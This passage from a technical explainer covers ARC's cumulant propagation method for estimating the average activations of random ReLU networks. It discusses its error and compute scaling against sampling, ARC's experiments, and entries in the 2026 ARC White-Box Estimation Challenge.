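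Wu and colleagues believe that the theorems extend to most activation functions, including ReLU. A polynomial's Hermite expansion has finitely many terms, so the discarded ones are easy to bound, but ReLU's has infinitely many. Wu and colleagues expect that cutting off the resulting formula for the cumulants after a fixed number of terms becomes more and more accurate as the width grows, though they don't expect the formula to converge at a fixed width. Statisticians have results of this kind, known as Edgeworth expansions, for sums of many independent variables, and a pre-activation is nearly such a sum, but nobody has yet carried out the analysis for these networks. A proof for ReLU would also have to show that very small variances are rare enough, because some of ReLU's Hermite coefficients grow without bound as a neuron's variance approaches zero.

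### A staircase of orders

The running times in the theorems follow from $K$ having to be a whole number. At order $K$, cumulant propagation has an MSE of order $n^{-K}$ and takes about $n^{K+1}$ operations. Sampling needs about $n^K$ runs, or $n^{K+2}$ operations, to match that MSE, so cumulant propagation is faster by a factor of $n$.

From order 3 upward, the compressed version takes only about $n^K$ operations. It works because the largest tensor has a simple structure. Three activations have a non-zero third-order cumulant partly because one of them is correlated with each of the other two, and products of covariances can describe this. Wu and colleagues show that the algorithm can write the whole tensor of $n^3$ entries as

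$$T_{ijk}=\sum_{t=1}^{J}A_{it}B_{jt}C_{kt},\quad\text{averaged over the orderings of } i,j,k,$$

where $J$ is proportional to $n$. To multiply $T$ by $W$, the algorithm replaces $A$, $B$ and $C$ with $WA$, $WB$ and $WC$. This takes about $n^3$ operations instead of $n^4$, and the final estimate is exactly the same. However, every layer adds another $6n$ terms to the sum, which is why the total compute grows with the square of the depth. At order 3 and width 256, Wu and colleagues' FLOP formulas imply that compression reduces the compute only up to about 27 hidden layers.

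When the target MSE is $n^{-K}$, the compressed version is thus faster than sampling by a factor of $n^2$. The theorem guarantees only a factor of $n$ because, if the target is slightly lower, sampling needs only a little more compute, while cumulant propagation has to move up to order $K+1$, which takes $n$ times as much compute.

| Target MSE | Order $K$ | Sampling | Basic version | Compressed version | Advantage of compressed version |
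|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n^{-1}$ | 1 | $n^3$ | $n^2$ | $n^2$ | $n$ |
| $n^{-1.1}$ | 2 | $n^{3.1}$ | $n^3$ | $n^3$ | $n^{0.1}$ |
| $n^{-2}$ | 2 | $n^4$ | $n^3$ | $n^3$ | $n$ |
| $n^{-2.1}$ | 3 | $n^{4.1}$ | $n^4$ | $n^3$ | $n^{1.1}$ |
| $n^{-3}$ | 3 | $n^5$ | $n^4$ | $n^3$ | $n^2$ |
| $n^{-3.1}$ | 4 | $n^{5.1}$ | $n^5$ | $n^4$ | $n^{1.1}$ |
| $n^{-4}$ | 4 | $n^6$ | $n^5$ | $n^4$ | $n^2$ |

Because the theorems cover every tolerance, they can guarantee only the smallest advantage, which occurs just after a step. There, the basic version has no advantage over sampling, and the compressed version is faster by a factor of $n$. The table also shows why Theorem 5.2 requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be of order $1/n^2$ or smaller. Compression doesn't help at order 2, so even the compressed version is barely faster than sampling for a target just below $n^{-1}$.

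ARC's augmented version also tracks part of the next order. This lowers the error by a constant factor but doesn't change the powers of $n$, so the steps remain.

The powers of $n$ describe how the advantage grows with width, not how large it is. At width 256, $n^2$ is 65,536, which is hundreds of times the advantage ARC measured with four hidden layers.

### Constants and depth

The Alignment Research Center describes its algorithm as "guaranteed to outperform Monte Carlo sampling at large enough width" for any given depth, and acknowledges that this guarantees nothing at any particular width. Suppose the compressed version at order 3 has a variance-normalized MSE of $c/n^3$ on networks with four hidden layers. By the leading terms of its FLOP formula, one run uses about as much compute as $64n$ forward passes, with which sampling would reach an MSE of $1/(64n)$. Cumulant propagation then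 wins if

$$\frac{c}{n^3}<\frac{1}{64n},\qquad\text{or}\qquad n>8\sqrt c.$$

The algorithm beats sampling at any width above 8 if $c$ is 1, but only at widths above 800 if $c$ is 10,000, in which case it loses at width 256. A proof that the MSE is $O(n^{-3})$ is consistent with either value of $c$.

The theorems hold the depth fixed, so their constants can also depend on depth in any way. This dependence can be extreme for polynomial activations. With $\phi(z)=z^2$ and weights of variance $2/n$, if one layer's pre-activations have mean square $q$, the next layer's have mean square about $6q^2$. Starting from 2, the mean square grows to 24, then 3,456, then about 72 million at the output of a network with only three hidden layers. The theorems cover this network and allow constants that large.

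For their own algorithm, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the MSE is at most

$$c_K\Big(\frac Ln\Big)^K,$$

where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. They base this on an informal analysis of the errors, and their measurements at width 256 roughly agree with it. A related result makes the ratio $L/n$ plausible. Hanin (2024), in *Random fully connected neural networks as perturbatively solvable hierarchies*, found that it acts as an effective depth, controlling how far a random network is from Gaussian and how strongly its neurons are correlated. But Hanin studied distributions over random weights, while cumulant propagation needs distributions over random inputs with the weights fixed, so the result doesn't prove the conjecture.

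If the error does grow this fast, depth quickly uses up the advantage of width. The compressed version takes about $n^KL^2$ operations. To reach an MSE of $(L/n)^K$, sampling needs $(n/L)^K$ runs of about $n^2L$ operations each. Ignoring constants, the advantage over sampling is

$$\frac{(n/L)^K\,n^2L}{n^KL^2}=\frac{n^2}{L^{K+1}}.$$

Doubling the depth reduces the advantage by a factor of 16 at order 3 and by a factor of 32 at order 4. The width needed to beat sampling at order 3 grows with the square of the depth, so a network with 32 hidden layers would have to be about 64 times as wide as one with 4. If depth grows in proportion to width, $L/n$ stays constant and the conjectured bound doesn't shrink. ARC's list of open problems includes matching sampling on such networks. Wu and colleagues believe that a different algorithm could keep the error from growing with depth, but they haven't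 found one.

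## What ARC measured on random networks

Wu and colleagues measured the error of cumulant propagation on random ReLU networks to see how large its advantage over sampling is at realistic widths. At width 256, its best versions had a mean squared error (MSE) around 1,000 times lower than plain sampling's with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with 4. With 8 hidden layers, these versions did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

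### The experiment

The networks had widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. With one hidden layer, cumulant propagation is exact. Wu and colleagues used five random seeds and varied the depth by cutting the same networks off at different layers instead of drawing new ones. Reusing networks makes the depths easier to compare, because differences between them don't come from a new random draw, but it also means that the results at different depths aren't independent.

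ARC ran cumulant propagation on each network at orders $K=1$ to 4, in four versions: basic, augmented, compressed, and both compressed and augmented. All four versions are the same at order 1, and compression changes nothing at order 2, which leaves 11 distinct algorithms. Compression changes the amount of compute but not the estimate, so the 11 algorithms produce seven different estimates for each network.

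To score the estimates, Wu and colleagues needed the true averages, which have no usable formula beyond one hidden layer. They used reference values from plain sampling with $2^{34}$ inputs per network, or about 17 billion. On the variance-normalized scale, these reference values have an MSE of

$$\frac{1}{2^{34}}\approx 5.8\times10^{-11}.$$

This noise is independent of the error in the estimate being tested, so on average the two add up:

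$$\text{measured MSE}=\text{true MSE}+5.8\times10^{-11}.$$

Noise in the reference therefore tends to make an estimator look slightly worse than it is. With 4 hidden layers, the effect is small. The compressed and augmented version at order 4 takes as much compute as about 34 million samples, which would give sampling an MSE of $2.9\times10^{-8}$. If the estimator is 100 times better, its MSE is $2.9\times10^{-10}$, and noise in the reference adds 20% to that. Every version that uses less compute has a larger MSE if its gain over sampling is similar, so the noise affects it less.

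It falls short only for the same version on networks with 2 hidden layers. The compute used equals that of drawing 26 million samples, so a thousandfold gain would mean an MSE of $3.9\times10^{-11}$, which is below the noise. Unless the noise is subtracted, even a perfect estimate would appear only about 660 times better than sampling. The reported factor of around 1,000 therefore presumably comes from the versions that use less compute.

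### Reading the plot

The central plot shows variance-normalized MSE against FLOPs on logarithmic axes. Plain sampling appears as a straight line of slope $-1$, because ten times the compute gives a tenth of the MSE.

Each cumulant propagation algorithm is a single point because its order and version fix both its compute and its error, with no sample count to vary. An algorithm whose point is below the line beats sampling. The point's vertical distance from the line is the reduction in MSE at equal compute, and its horizontal distance is the reduction in compute at equal MSE.

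The table converts each algorithm's compute into samples, using the leading terms of Wu and colleagues' FLOP formulas at width 256. An algorithm beats sampling if its normalized MSE is less than 1 divided by its number of samples in the table.

| Algorithm | 2 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers | 8 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Order 2, basic | 610 | 730 | 810 |
| Order 3, compressed | 8,400 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
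| Order 3, compressed and augmented | 35,000 | 57,000 | 96,000 |
| Order 4, compressed | 1.6 million | 3.2 million | 6.4 million |
| Order 4, compressed and augmented | 26 million | 34 million | 45 million |

With 4 hidden layers, the algorithms use between about a million and 22 trillion FLOPs. Wu and colleagues refer to this range when they say they beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Sampling is a weak baseline at the low end, where the budget allows only one or two runs of the network.

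The points are also far apart in compute. With 4 hidden layers, the compressed version at order 4 takes 57 times as much compute as the augmented version at order 3. Suppose the order-3 estimate has a hundredfold advantage over sampling at its own budget. A user with slightly too little compute for order 4 would still have only that estimate, while sampling would have improved almost 57-fold, leaving an advantage of less than twofold. The gains were therefore measured at the budgets that suit the algorithm best. At budgets in between, a user could spend the leftover compute on samples and combine the two estimates, but the experiments don't test this.

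### Gains at width 256

The compressed versions achieved the gains of 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 with 4. These are gains in MSE, and typical error falls only by their square root. On a network with 4 hidden layers, the compressed algorithm at order 3 uses as much compute as 16,000 samples. Sampling with that compute would have a typical error of about 0.006, on outputs whose true means have a typical size of 1.2. A gain of 10 to 100 in MSE reduces that error to between 0.002 and 0.0006.

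All these gains are in FLOPs, not running time.

The loss with 8 hidden layers fits the conjectured growth of the error with depth. Starting from an advantage of 1,000 with 2 hidden layers, and dividing by 16 at order 3 or 32 at order 4 for each doubling of the depth, the compressed version's advantage would be:

- Order 3: about 60 with 4 hidden layers and 4 with 8.
- Order 4: about 30 with 4 hidden layers and 1 with 8.

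These figures are rough because Wu and colleagues report the gains only to about the nearest power of ten and don't separate them by order. But they match the measurements, in which order 4 starts to lose at 8 hidden layers and order 3 does not.

Wu and colleagues also tested how the error grows with depth by running the basic version on networks of width 256 and plotting its MSE against the number of hidden layers, $L$. In the deeper networks, the MSE at order $K$ grew roughly in proportion to $L^K$. At that rate, going from 4 to 12 hidden layers multiplies the error by 3 at order 1 and by 81 at order 4. The normalized error of sampling is $1/N$ at every depth.

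Part of the growth in cumulant propagation's normalized error comes from the normalization, because the output varies less in deeper networks. The same absolute error counts almost twice as much with 8 hidden layers as with 4, so the absolute error grows more slowly than the normalized error. The normalization is still fair in a comparison with sampling, because sampling is more accurate when the output varies less.

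Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, acknowledge that the methods "break down as the depth grows", though they are "very confident" that better ones exist. The paper's experiments stop at 12 hidden layers. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, found that cumulant propagation does worse than sampling in networks of the same width with 32 layers.

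### Narrow networks

Cumulant propagation does badly in narrow networks, especially deep ones. Wu and colleagues left points off their plots when the normalized MSE was above 10, which is ten times worse than running the network once on a random input.

In these networks, raising $K$ can also make the estimate worse, even though the algorithm then tracks more information and uses far more compute. The conjectured bound $c_K(L/n)^K$ suggests why. Going from order $K$ to order $K+1$ multiplies it by

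$$\frac{c_{K+1}}{c_K}\cdot\frac Ln.$$

The constants are unknown, but suppose each is ten times the one before. Raising the order then lowers the bound only if the network is more than ten times as wide as it is deep. With 12 hidden layers, each increase in order roughly halves the bound at width 256 but multiplies it by 7.5 at width 16.

A user therefore can't safely choose the highest order $K$ that the budget allows. Choosing $K$ requires knowing how cumulant propagation performs on networks of the given width and depth, and so far that knowledge has come from comparing it with sampling.

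In wide networks, the error falls with width as the theory predicts. With 4 hidden layers, doubling the width should divide the MSE by 2, 4, 8 and 16 at orders 1, 2, 3 and 4. For each order, Wu and colleagues drew a line with the predicted slope through the result for the widest network, and the results for other wide networks fell close to it. This is the main evidence that the scaling holds for ReLU, which the theorems don't cover.

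### Removing the two corrections

Wu and colleagues tested whether power cumulants and the full trace are necessary by rerunning the experiments without either. The MSE then no longer decreased with width at any order, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling at width 256.

The order 1 case can be checked by hand. Without the full trace, the algorithm assumes every pre-activation has variance 1. In the first layer the true variance is about 2, so the mean activation is $\sqrt2/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.56$, but the algorithm calculates $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$. Its estimate of every neuron's mean is about 29% too low, however wide the network is. ARC's original 2022 version of mean propagation also tracked only the means.

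Wu and colleagues removed both corrections together, but their results partly show which omission caused each failure. At order 1, the failure comes from the missing trace, because power cumulants make no difference there. At orders 2 and 4, the trace has no effect, so the failures come from the missing power cumulants. Either omission could be responsible at order 3.

### Other activation functions

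Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison at width 256 with two smooth activation functions, to check whether the results depended on some peculiarity of ReLU, such as its sharp corner at zero or the simple formulas for its Gaussian averages. They used GELU, a popular alternative to ReLU defined as $z\,\Phi(z)$, and tanh, an S-shaped function whose values stay between $-1$ and 1.

With tanh, reversing the sign of a network's input reverses the sign of its output, because $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$. The average output is therefore exactly zero, leaving nothing to estimate. Wu and colleagues broke this symmetry by adding a random constant, called a bias, to each neuron after the first hidden layer. Cumulant propagation handles biases easily because adding a constant to a neuron changes only its mean.

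Both functions also required a different method for calculating the Gaussian averages, which have exact formulas for ReLU. Wu and colleagues approximated each average with a weighted sum over 100 fixed points. They concede that this is arguably not "sample-free" and therefore arguably not mechanistic. However, the points are values of a single neuron's pre-activation, and the algorithm never runs the network on them.

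The results for both functions were qualitatively similar to those for ReLU, so the advantage probably doesn't depend on ReLU in particular. But all three tests used independent Gaussian weights, with variances chosen to keep the signal at a steady size. Wu and colleagues list the algorithm's performance on weights with a different distribution as an open question.

### A stronger baseline

Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo, which improved on plain sampling by a factor of between 1 and 10.

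Even if the improvement were tenfold everywhere, cumulant propagation would keep an advantage of around 100 with 2 hidden layers. With 4 hidden layers, its advantage would fall to between 1 and 10, where 1 means no advantage. The thousandfold result with 2 hidden layers is therefore much safer than the result with 4, which a moderately better sampler could overturn. The range of 1 to 10 also applies only to the quasi-Monte Carlo method that ARC tried, and other samplers could do better.

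Hilton and colleagues do not count quasi-Monte Carlo as mechanistic. If it narrowly beat ARC's algorithm, the algorithm's comparison with plain Monte Carlo sampling would still hold, but the practical reason to prefer the algorithm would be gone.

### What five seeds can reveal

Five networks may be too few to support a claim about random networks in general, depending on how much the error varies between networks. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) gives some indication of this variation, though for much deeper networks. Henry, a participant in the 2026 contest, ran ARC's code at order 2 on 40 networks of width 256 with 32 layers. The MSE had a mean of $6.3\times10^{-5}$, a median of $5.4\times10^{-5}$ and a standard deviation of $3.8\times10^{-5}$.

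The standard deviation is thus about 60% of the mean, so an average over five networks has a standard error of $60\%/\sqrt5$, or about 27%. This error is negligible next to a gain of 1,000 or even 10. On a logarithmic plot, it moves a point by about a tenth of a power of ten. Wu and colleagues left the error bars off their plots for width 256 because they would have been too small to read. The error does matter where an algorithm and sampling are nearly equal, as they may be with 8 hidden layers.

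Five networks provide much less evidence about rare exceptions. If the algorithm failed badly on one random network in ten, a sample of five would include none of those networks 59% of the time. If it failed on one in a hundred, the sample would include none of them 95% of the time. At 95% confidence, five successes rule out only failure rates above 45%. The theorems don't rule out rare failures either, because they too concern only the average.

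Averaging over output neurons also hides exceptions, but only up to a limit. A network of width 256 has 256 outputs, and squared errors can't be negative, so no output can have a squared error more than 256 times the network's average. If that average is a thousand times lower than sampling's, even the worst possible output would have a squared error about four times lower than sampling's average. If it is a hundred times lower, one output could have a squared error 2.6 times higher than sampling's average, but only if the estimates for all the others were perfect.

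## An open contest with better samplers and deeper networks

ARC's experiments used networks with at most 12 hidden layers and compared cumulant propagation with plain sampling and one quasi-Monte Carlo method. The 2026 ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge offered $150,000 in prizes and let anyone try to do better on deeper networks, using any method. Improved samplers did best on networks of width 256 with 32 layers, while an order-3 cumulant method beat plain sampling by a factor of more than 200 on networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers.

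### The task and the score

An entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of every neuron in every layer. Only the last layer counts toward the ranking. The contest leaves out the final weight matrix, so the scored averages are taken after the last ReLU. Hilton and colleagues say this omission makes essentially no difference. They allowed black-box sampling, but "strongly expect" the best possible algorithms to avoid it entirely.

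AIcrowd's *Scoring Model* defines the score on one network as

$$s=\text{MSE}\times\max\Big(0.1,\ \frac CB\Big),$$

where $C$ is the compute used and $B$ is the budget. Lower is better, and an entry that exceeds the budget on a network gets the score for guessing zero. AIcrowd's main contest page at one point printed a floor of 0.5 instead of 0.1, but graded entries show that 0.1 was the value in both phases. Henry's Phase 1 entry had a multiplier of 0.169. In Phase 2, according to the participant's write-up *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), entries that used less than a tenth of the budget had a multiplier of 0.1.

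Above the floor, this score is equivalent to a comparison at equal compute. If plain sampling uses half the budget, its MSE doubles and its multiplier halves, so its score still equals the MSE it would reach with the whole budget. Dividing that score by another entry's score gives the other entry's advantage at equal compute. Below the floor, using less compute no longer lowers the multiplier.

The budget allowed about 65,000 plain forward passes in both phases and in the warm-up round, which used networks of width 256 with 8 layers. The rounds therefore differed in network shape but hardly at all in how much sampling an entry could do.

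AIcrowd ran every Phase 1 entry on 50 public and 50 private networks and showed the results for the public ones on the public leaderboard. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out an entry that used the same number of FLOPs on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones, as if it were detecting the public networks. AIcrowd replied that only a final run on newly generated networks would decide the prizes, with up to two entries per team. The scores below come from the public leaderboard or from participants' own tests, so they are provisional.

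### Why moment methods stalled at 32 layers

In the warm-up round, the best entries appear to have combined variants of ARC's order-3 algorithm with learned networks that took its cumulants as input. Phase 1 made the target networks four times as deep. Afterward, AIcrowd reported that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

*A technique census of Phase 1* collects participants' measurements of what went wrong. One participant, hyojun_kwon, found that the gain from ARC's order-3 algorithm fell from a factor of 46 with 4 layers to 1.3 with 32, where the algorithm was also unstable. The error grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 with successive doublings of the depth. The last factor exceeds the factor of 8 by which the conjectured bound $(L/n)^3$ grows per doubling, but over all three doublings the error grew about 290-fold, compared with 512-fold for the bound.

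The same participant traced the problem to how errors accumulate across layers. With the standard weight variance, a small error in a layer's estimated means reaches the next layer at about the same size. Every layer also adds an error of its own, so the total is large after 32 layers. Sampling avoids this accumulation because each run calculates exactly what the network does to one input, however deep the network is. The only error comes from which inputs the sampler happened to draw.

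Correcting the errors one layer at a time doesn't work well either. Henry found that errors from different layers partly cancel, so a correction that makes one layer more accurate can reduce the cancellation and make the final estimate worse. Fitting the corrections to the behavior of all the layers together worked better. Henry's entry reached an MSE of $5.9\times10^{-6}$, roughly a tenth of the error of ARC's order-2 code on networks of this shape, but its score was still about 1.5 times worse than plain sampling's.

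To test how much of the trouble comes from accumulated error, Pepper supplied the method with the true means and covariances at every layer, which no real entry could have. With them, the method beat sampling by a factor of 4.7 at equal compute, according to the census. So a Gaussian approximation can be accurate enough for a single layer of these networks, and the difficulty is in reaching the last layer with the right mean and covariance.

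Moment methods also could not make good use of a large budget. Henry compared an analytic method with plain sampling at equal compute, which for this shape meant 512 samples. The two nearly tied, with a median error ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.38). But the contest budget allowed more than a hundred times as many samples. Sampling's error falls in proportion, while the analytic method's estimate stays the same unless it moves to a higher order, and higher orders helped little at this depth.

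### Spreading the inputs more evenly

Several teams improved on plain sampling without looking at the weights. The simplest method, antithetic sampling, draws inputs in opposite pairs, $x$ and $-x$, so that any part of the output that changes sign with the input cancels exactly. The team amalgonim found that it reduced the error by at most 5%, so little of a deep ReLU network's variation seems to come from the part that changes sign.

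A lattice helped more, reducing the error by a factor of 1.73 in amalgonim's tests. One takes the multiples $g, 2g, 3g, \ldots$ of a fixed vector $g$ and keeps only the fractional part of each entry. With a good choice of $g$, the points fill the unit cube without the clumps and gaps of independent draws. A random shift of the whole pattern keeps the estimate unbiased, and a standard formula converts each entry from uniform to Gaussian. Another participant, omer_kiraz, found that two common choices of $g$ differed by a factor of 2 in MSE with the same number of points.

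The most successful way of spreading the inputs used a property of ReLU. Multiplying a number by a positive constant multiplies its ReLU by the same constant, and the contest's networks have no biases, so $M(cx)=c\,M(x)$ for any $c>0$. The length and direction of a Gaussian input are independent, and therefore

$$\mathbb E[M(X)]=\mathbb E\big[\|X\|\big]\cdot\mathbb E[M(U)],$$

where $U$ is a random direction. The average length has an exact formula and is about 15.98 for 256 entries. Only the average over directions is left to estimate. This step alone removes just 5% or so of the variance, because the length of such an input varies by only about 4%. Its main benefit is that mathematicians know how to spread directions very evenly.

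The set skye_nygaard used consists of 129 systems, each with 256 perpendicular axes. Any two axes from different systems have a dot product of $\pm\tfrac1{16}$, which is as close to perpendicular as all such pairs can be at once. Taking both directions along every axis gives $129\cdot256\cdot2=66{,}048$ points. The average of any polynomial of degree 5 or less over these points equals its average over all directions. Much of the variation in the network's output behaves like a low-degree polynomial, although the output itself isn't a polynomial.

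This entry scored $1.55\times10^{-7}$, a 4.2-fold improvement over plain sampling's $6.47\times10^{-7}$. Its raw error was 2.7 times lower than plain sampling's, and the rest of the improvement came from Strassen-style multiplication, which reduced the compute to 64% of the budget. A plain sampler could multiply its matrices the same way, so 2.7 is the better measure of what the directions contributed.

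A participant called kaileh57 proved that any other fixed set of up to 66,048 directions, even with unequal positive weights, can beat this one by at most about 0.02% on the measure of unevenness that determines the expected error. The proof applies to a standard approximation for very wide networks with 32 layers. To do much better with that many directions, an entry has to adapt to the particular network, use negative weights or combine sampling with another method.

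### Samplers that read the weights

Depth makes many neurons predictable. After 32 layers, different inputs give similar activations, so a neuron's pre-activation often has a mean several standard deviations away from zero. A team called SOX roughly calculated each neuron's mean and standard deviation, then sorted the neurons into three types. Neurons whose mean is more than three standard deviations below zero are practically always off, so the program can leave them out of later multiplications. Neurons whose mean is equally far above zero are practically always on, so their ReLU does nothing and the program can treat them as linear. The program needs sampling mainly for the neurons in between.

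This routing reached an MSE of $2.18\times10^{-7}$, but it could remove neurons that rarely turn on and may still matter. When the participant ely2sh kept only neurons that were active in at least 16 pilot runs, up from 8, the MSE doubled and the layers became only about 7% narrower.

Control variates use the weights differently. Suppose that on each sampled input we record both the output $Y$ and some other quantity $Z$ whose true mean we know. If the sample average of $Z$ is too high and $Z$ tends to rise with $Y$, the average of $Y$ is probably too high as well. The corrected estimate is

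$$\bar Y-\beta\,\big(\bar Z-\mathbb E[Z]\big),$$

and with the best $\beta$ its variance is $1-\rho^2$ times the original, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $Y$ and $Z$. A correlation of 0.9 would cut the error by a factor of about 5.

In these networks, a natural choice for $Z$ is the activations of an earlier layer, with their means estimated by a moment method. The first layer's means are exact, but its fluctuations correlate only weakly with those 31 layers later, and using them slightly increased the error in amalgonim's tests. Using layer 6, hyojun_kwon reduced the error by a factor of 2.39 on held-out networks. With exact means for the second-to-last layer, the factor would have been 110. But the moment method's errors grow from layer to layer, and any error in $\mathbb E[Z]$ biases the final estimate, so the hybrid's accuracy is limited by the moment method's accuracy at the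 chosen layer.

The gains from these improvements don't simply multiply, because the improvements often remove the same variation. The participant qi_zhang5 found that a control variate improved results by a factor of 1.42 with independent inputs but only 1.04 with evenly spread inputs. Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, nevertheless combined structured directions with an analytic calculation for the early layers and a fitted control variate, and scored $9.1\times10^{-8}$. According to the census, the control variate reduced the MSE by 17.6% (confidence interval 8% to 26%).

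The table gives participants' scores on the public networks, in units of $10^{-7}$. The participant pranay212 combined routing with a related set of directions. The participant ednacob led the public leaderboard after AIcrowd's final rescoring of Phase 1.

| Phase 1 method | MSE | Share of budget | Score | Advantage over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 6.47 | 100% | 6.47 | 1 |
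| Moment chain with fitted corrections (Henry) | 58.9 | 17% | 9.97 | 0.65 |
| Evenly spread directions (skye_nygaard) | 2.42 | 64% | 1.55 | 4.2 |
| Routing by neuron type (SOX) | 2.18 | 71% | 1.55 | 4.2 |
| Directions and routing (pranay212) | 1.55 | 80% | 1.23 | 5.3 |
| Directions and control variate (Team Puffi) | 1.89 | 48% | 0.91 | 7.1 |
| Unpublished method (ednacob) | 0.36 | 51% | 0.18 | 35 |

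Beating plain sampling was therefore far from enough to win. The participant konstantin_baltsat, who used the same 66,048 directions as skye_nygaard, beat it by a factor of 4.5 and finished 40th on the public leaderboard. If an estimator based on reasoning from the weights had beaten plain sampling fourfold, it would have met ARC's usual standard on these networks, but a user would still have had better options.

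When the census closed in August 2026, nobody outside ednacob's team knew how the leading entry worked. Its raw error was about a fifth of that of the evenly spread directions. A theorem by kaileh57 seems to rule out an error that low for a fixed set of the same number of directions, so the entry probably adapts to the network in some way, but it may or may not use sampling.

### Wider and shallower networks

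For Phase 2, the organizers quadrupled the networks' width and halved their depth to 16 layers. They said they wanted to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, though they expected that depth to still be a challenge.

ARC's conjecture about depth suggests how much this should help. Ignoring constants, it puts the advantage of order-3 cumulant propagation over plain sampling at $n^2/L^4$:

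| Round | Width | Layers | $n^2/L^4$ | Methods that did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 16 | Order-3 cumulants with learned networks |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/16 | Variations of sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 16 | Apparently cumulant methods |

Because the formula leaves out constants, a value of 16 doesn't predict a sixteenfold advantage. But it correctly identifies Phase 1 as the exception, and its value is 256 times larger for Phase 2's network shape than for Phase 1's. Henry's measurements agree on the direction. The depth at which plain sampling overtakes the analytic method rose from less than 24 layers at width 64 to about 32 at width 256 and at least 48 at width 1,024.

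Even the covariance propagation code in the contest's starter kit now beat plain sampling. Its MSE was about $4\times10^{-6}$, compared with roughly $6\times10^{-5}$ for order 2 in Phase 1, and it used 2.35% of the budget. Adjusted for the compute it used, it was about 13 times better than sampling, but the 10% floor on compute limited its score to 3 times better.

*Everything we tried* is the most detailed public account of an order-3 method in Phase 2. It is by 504aldo, a one-person team that ranked about tenth in September 2026. ARC's compressed order-3 algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget on these networks, so 504aldo had to reduce the compute before entering.

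Most of the compute goes into tracking where departures from a Gaussian come from. Each ReLU layer creates new third-order cumulants, which the weights of all later layers then transform. By layer 16 there are 15 such contributions, one from each earlier layer. Those from the first few layers still matter at that point. When 504aldo kept only the four most recent contributions, the MSE rose to $1.0\times10^{-6}$, nearly 50 times that of the final version.

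The team found three main ways to save compute without losing much accuracy:

- It rearranged the algebra so that each contribution needed about four large matrix multiplications per layer instead of seven, with the same result.
- It compressed the older contributions. After several layers they vary mainly in a few hundred directions out of 1,024, so smaller matrices can describe them.
- It used Strassen-style multiplication, which the organizers later confirmed was allowed.

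The team also halved the error by including an approximation to part of the fourth-order cumulants. Tracking them properly would have used nearly the whole budget, but 504aldo noticed that one component was close to a multiple of the covariance matrix, with one multiplier per layer. The multipliers came from a fit to 8 public networks, and the team can't explain why the relationship holds.

The final version had an MSE of $2.13\times10^{-8}$ at 25% of the budget, for a score of $5.4\times10^{-9}$. By 504aldo's figures, plain sampling scores about $1.2\times10^{-6}$ on these networks, so the advantage is about 220-fold. ARC reported no advantage this large for networks with 4 hidden layers. The leading entry at the time was about twice as good as this one.

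A better sampler probably wouldn't have closed this gap. If Team Puffi's sevenfold improvement carried over from Phase 1, its score would be about $1.7\times10^{-7}$, still 30 times worse than 504aldo's. Even a 35-fold improvement, like that of the leading Phase 1 entry, would leave a sixfold gap. The allowance of forward passes was almost the same in both phases, so the change in network shape was enough to reverse the result. Whether reading the weights beats sampling on random networks therefore depends on their shape, and can't be settled from either phase alone.

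### Blends and the meaning of "mechanistic"

The simplest hybrid averages two finished estimates. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* describes a Phase 2 entry that gave 75% of the weight to covariance propagation and 25% to an improved sampler. On 100 public networks, the sampler's MSE was 2.65 times that of covariance propagation, but the blend's error was 24.85% lower than that of covariance propagation alone.

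This works because the two errors are nearly unrelated, with a correlation of only 0.038. If two estimates have uncorrelated errors with mean squares $A$ and $B$, weighting them in the best proportion gives an MSE of

$$\frac{AB}{A+B}.$$

With $A=1$ and $B=2.65$, this is 0.73, a reduction of 27%. The small correlation and the choice of a round number for the weights account for the rest.

However, the improvement depends on the contest's scoring rule. Covariance propagation used 2.35% of the budget and the blend used 9.35%, but both got the minimum multiplier of 0.1, so the extra sampling added no penalty. If all compute had counted, the blend would have scored three times worse than covariance propagation alone, because it used four times as much compute to reduce the error by a quarter.

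Blending also helps little when one estimate is much better than the other. If 504aldo had spent the unused three quarters of the budget on plain sampling, the sampling estimate would have had an MSE of about $1.6\times10^{-6}$, and the best blend would have reduced the error by 1.3% while quadrupling the compute. The team also tried using samples in a control variate on top of its analytic method. It calculated that the control variate would need to reduce the variance by a factor of at least 33 to be worthwhile, but the best factor the team could achieve was 1.5.

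Other hybrids are harder to separate into sampling and deduction. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* describes a Phase 1 entry that used quasi-Monte Carlo for the first 31 layers and a formula for the last. The formula is a deduction from the weights, but its assumptions about the previous layer come from a sample. According to the census, this entry scored $4.98\times10^{-7}$, better than plain sampling but worse than the best pure samplers. Control variates reverse the roles by using a deductive estimate of an early layer to correct a sampler.

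By Winer's rule, neither method is mechanistic, because both treat the inputs they tested as typical of the rest. Using evenly spread directions isn't mechanistic either, even though it involves no randomness and relies on a mathematical property of ReLU. By contrast, 504aldo's method never runs the network on an input, but some of its constants were fitted to example networks rather than derived.

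The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for algorithmic ideas as well as for scores. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC expressed less interest in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or careful code optimization, but clever samplers could still qualify if they used "interesting structural observations". The score prizes did not depend on this distinction, so the contest could show which method was most accurate without establishing whether that method was mechanistic.

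### How small an error the contest could measure

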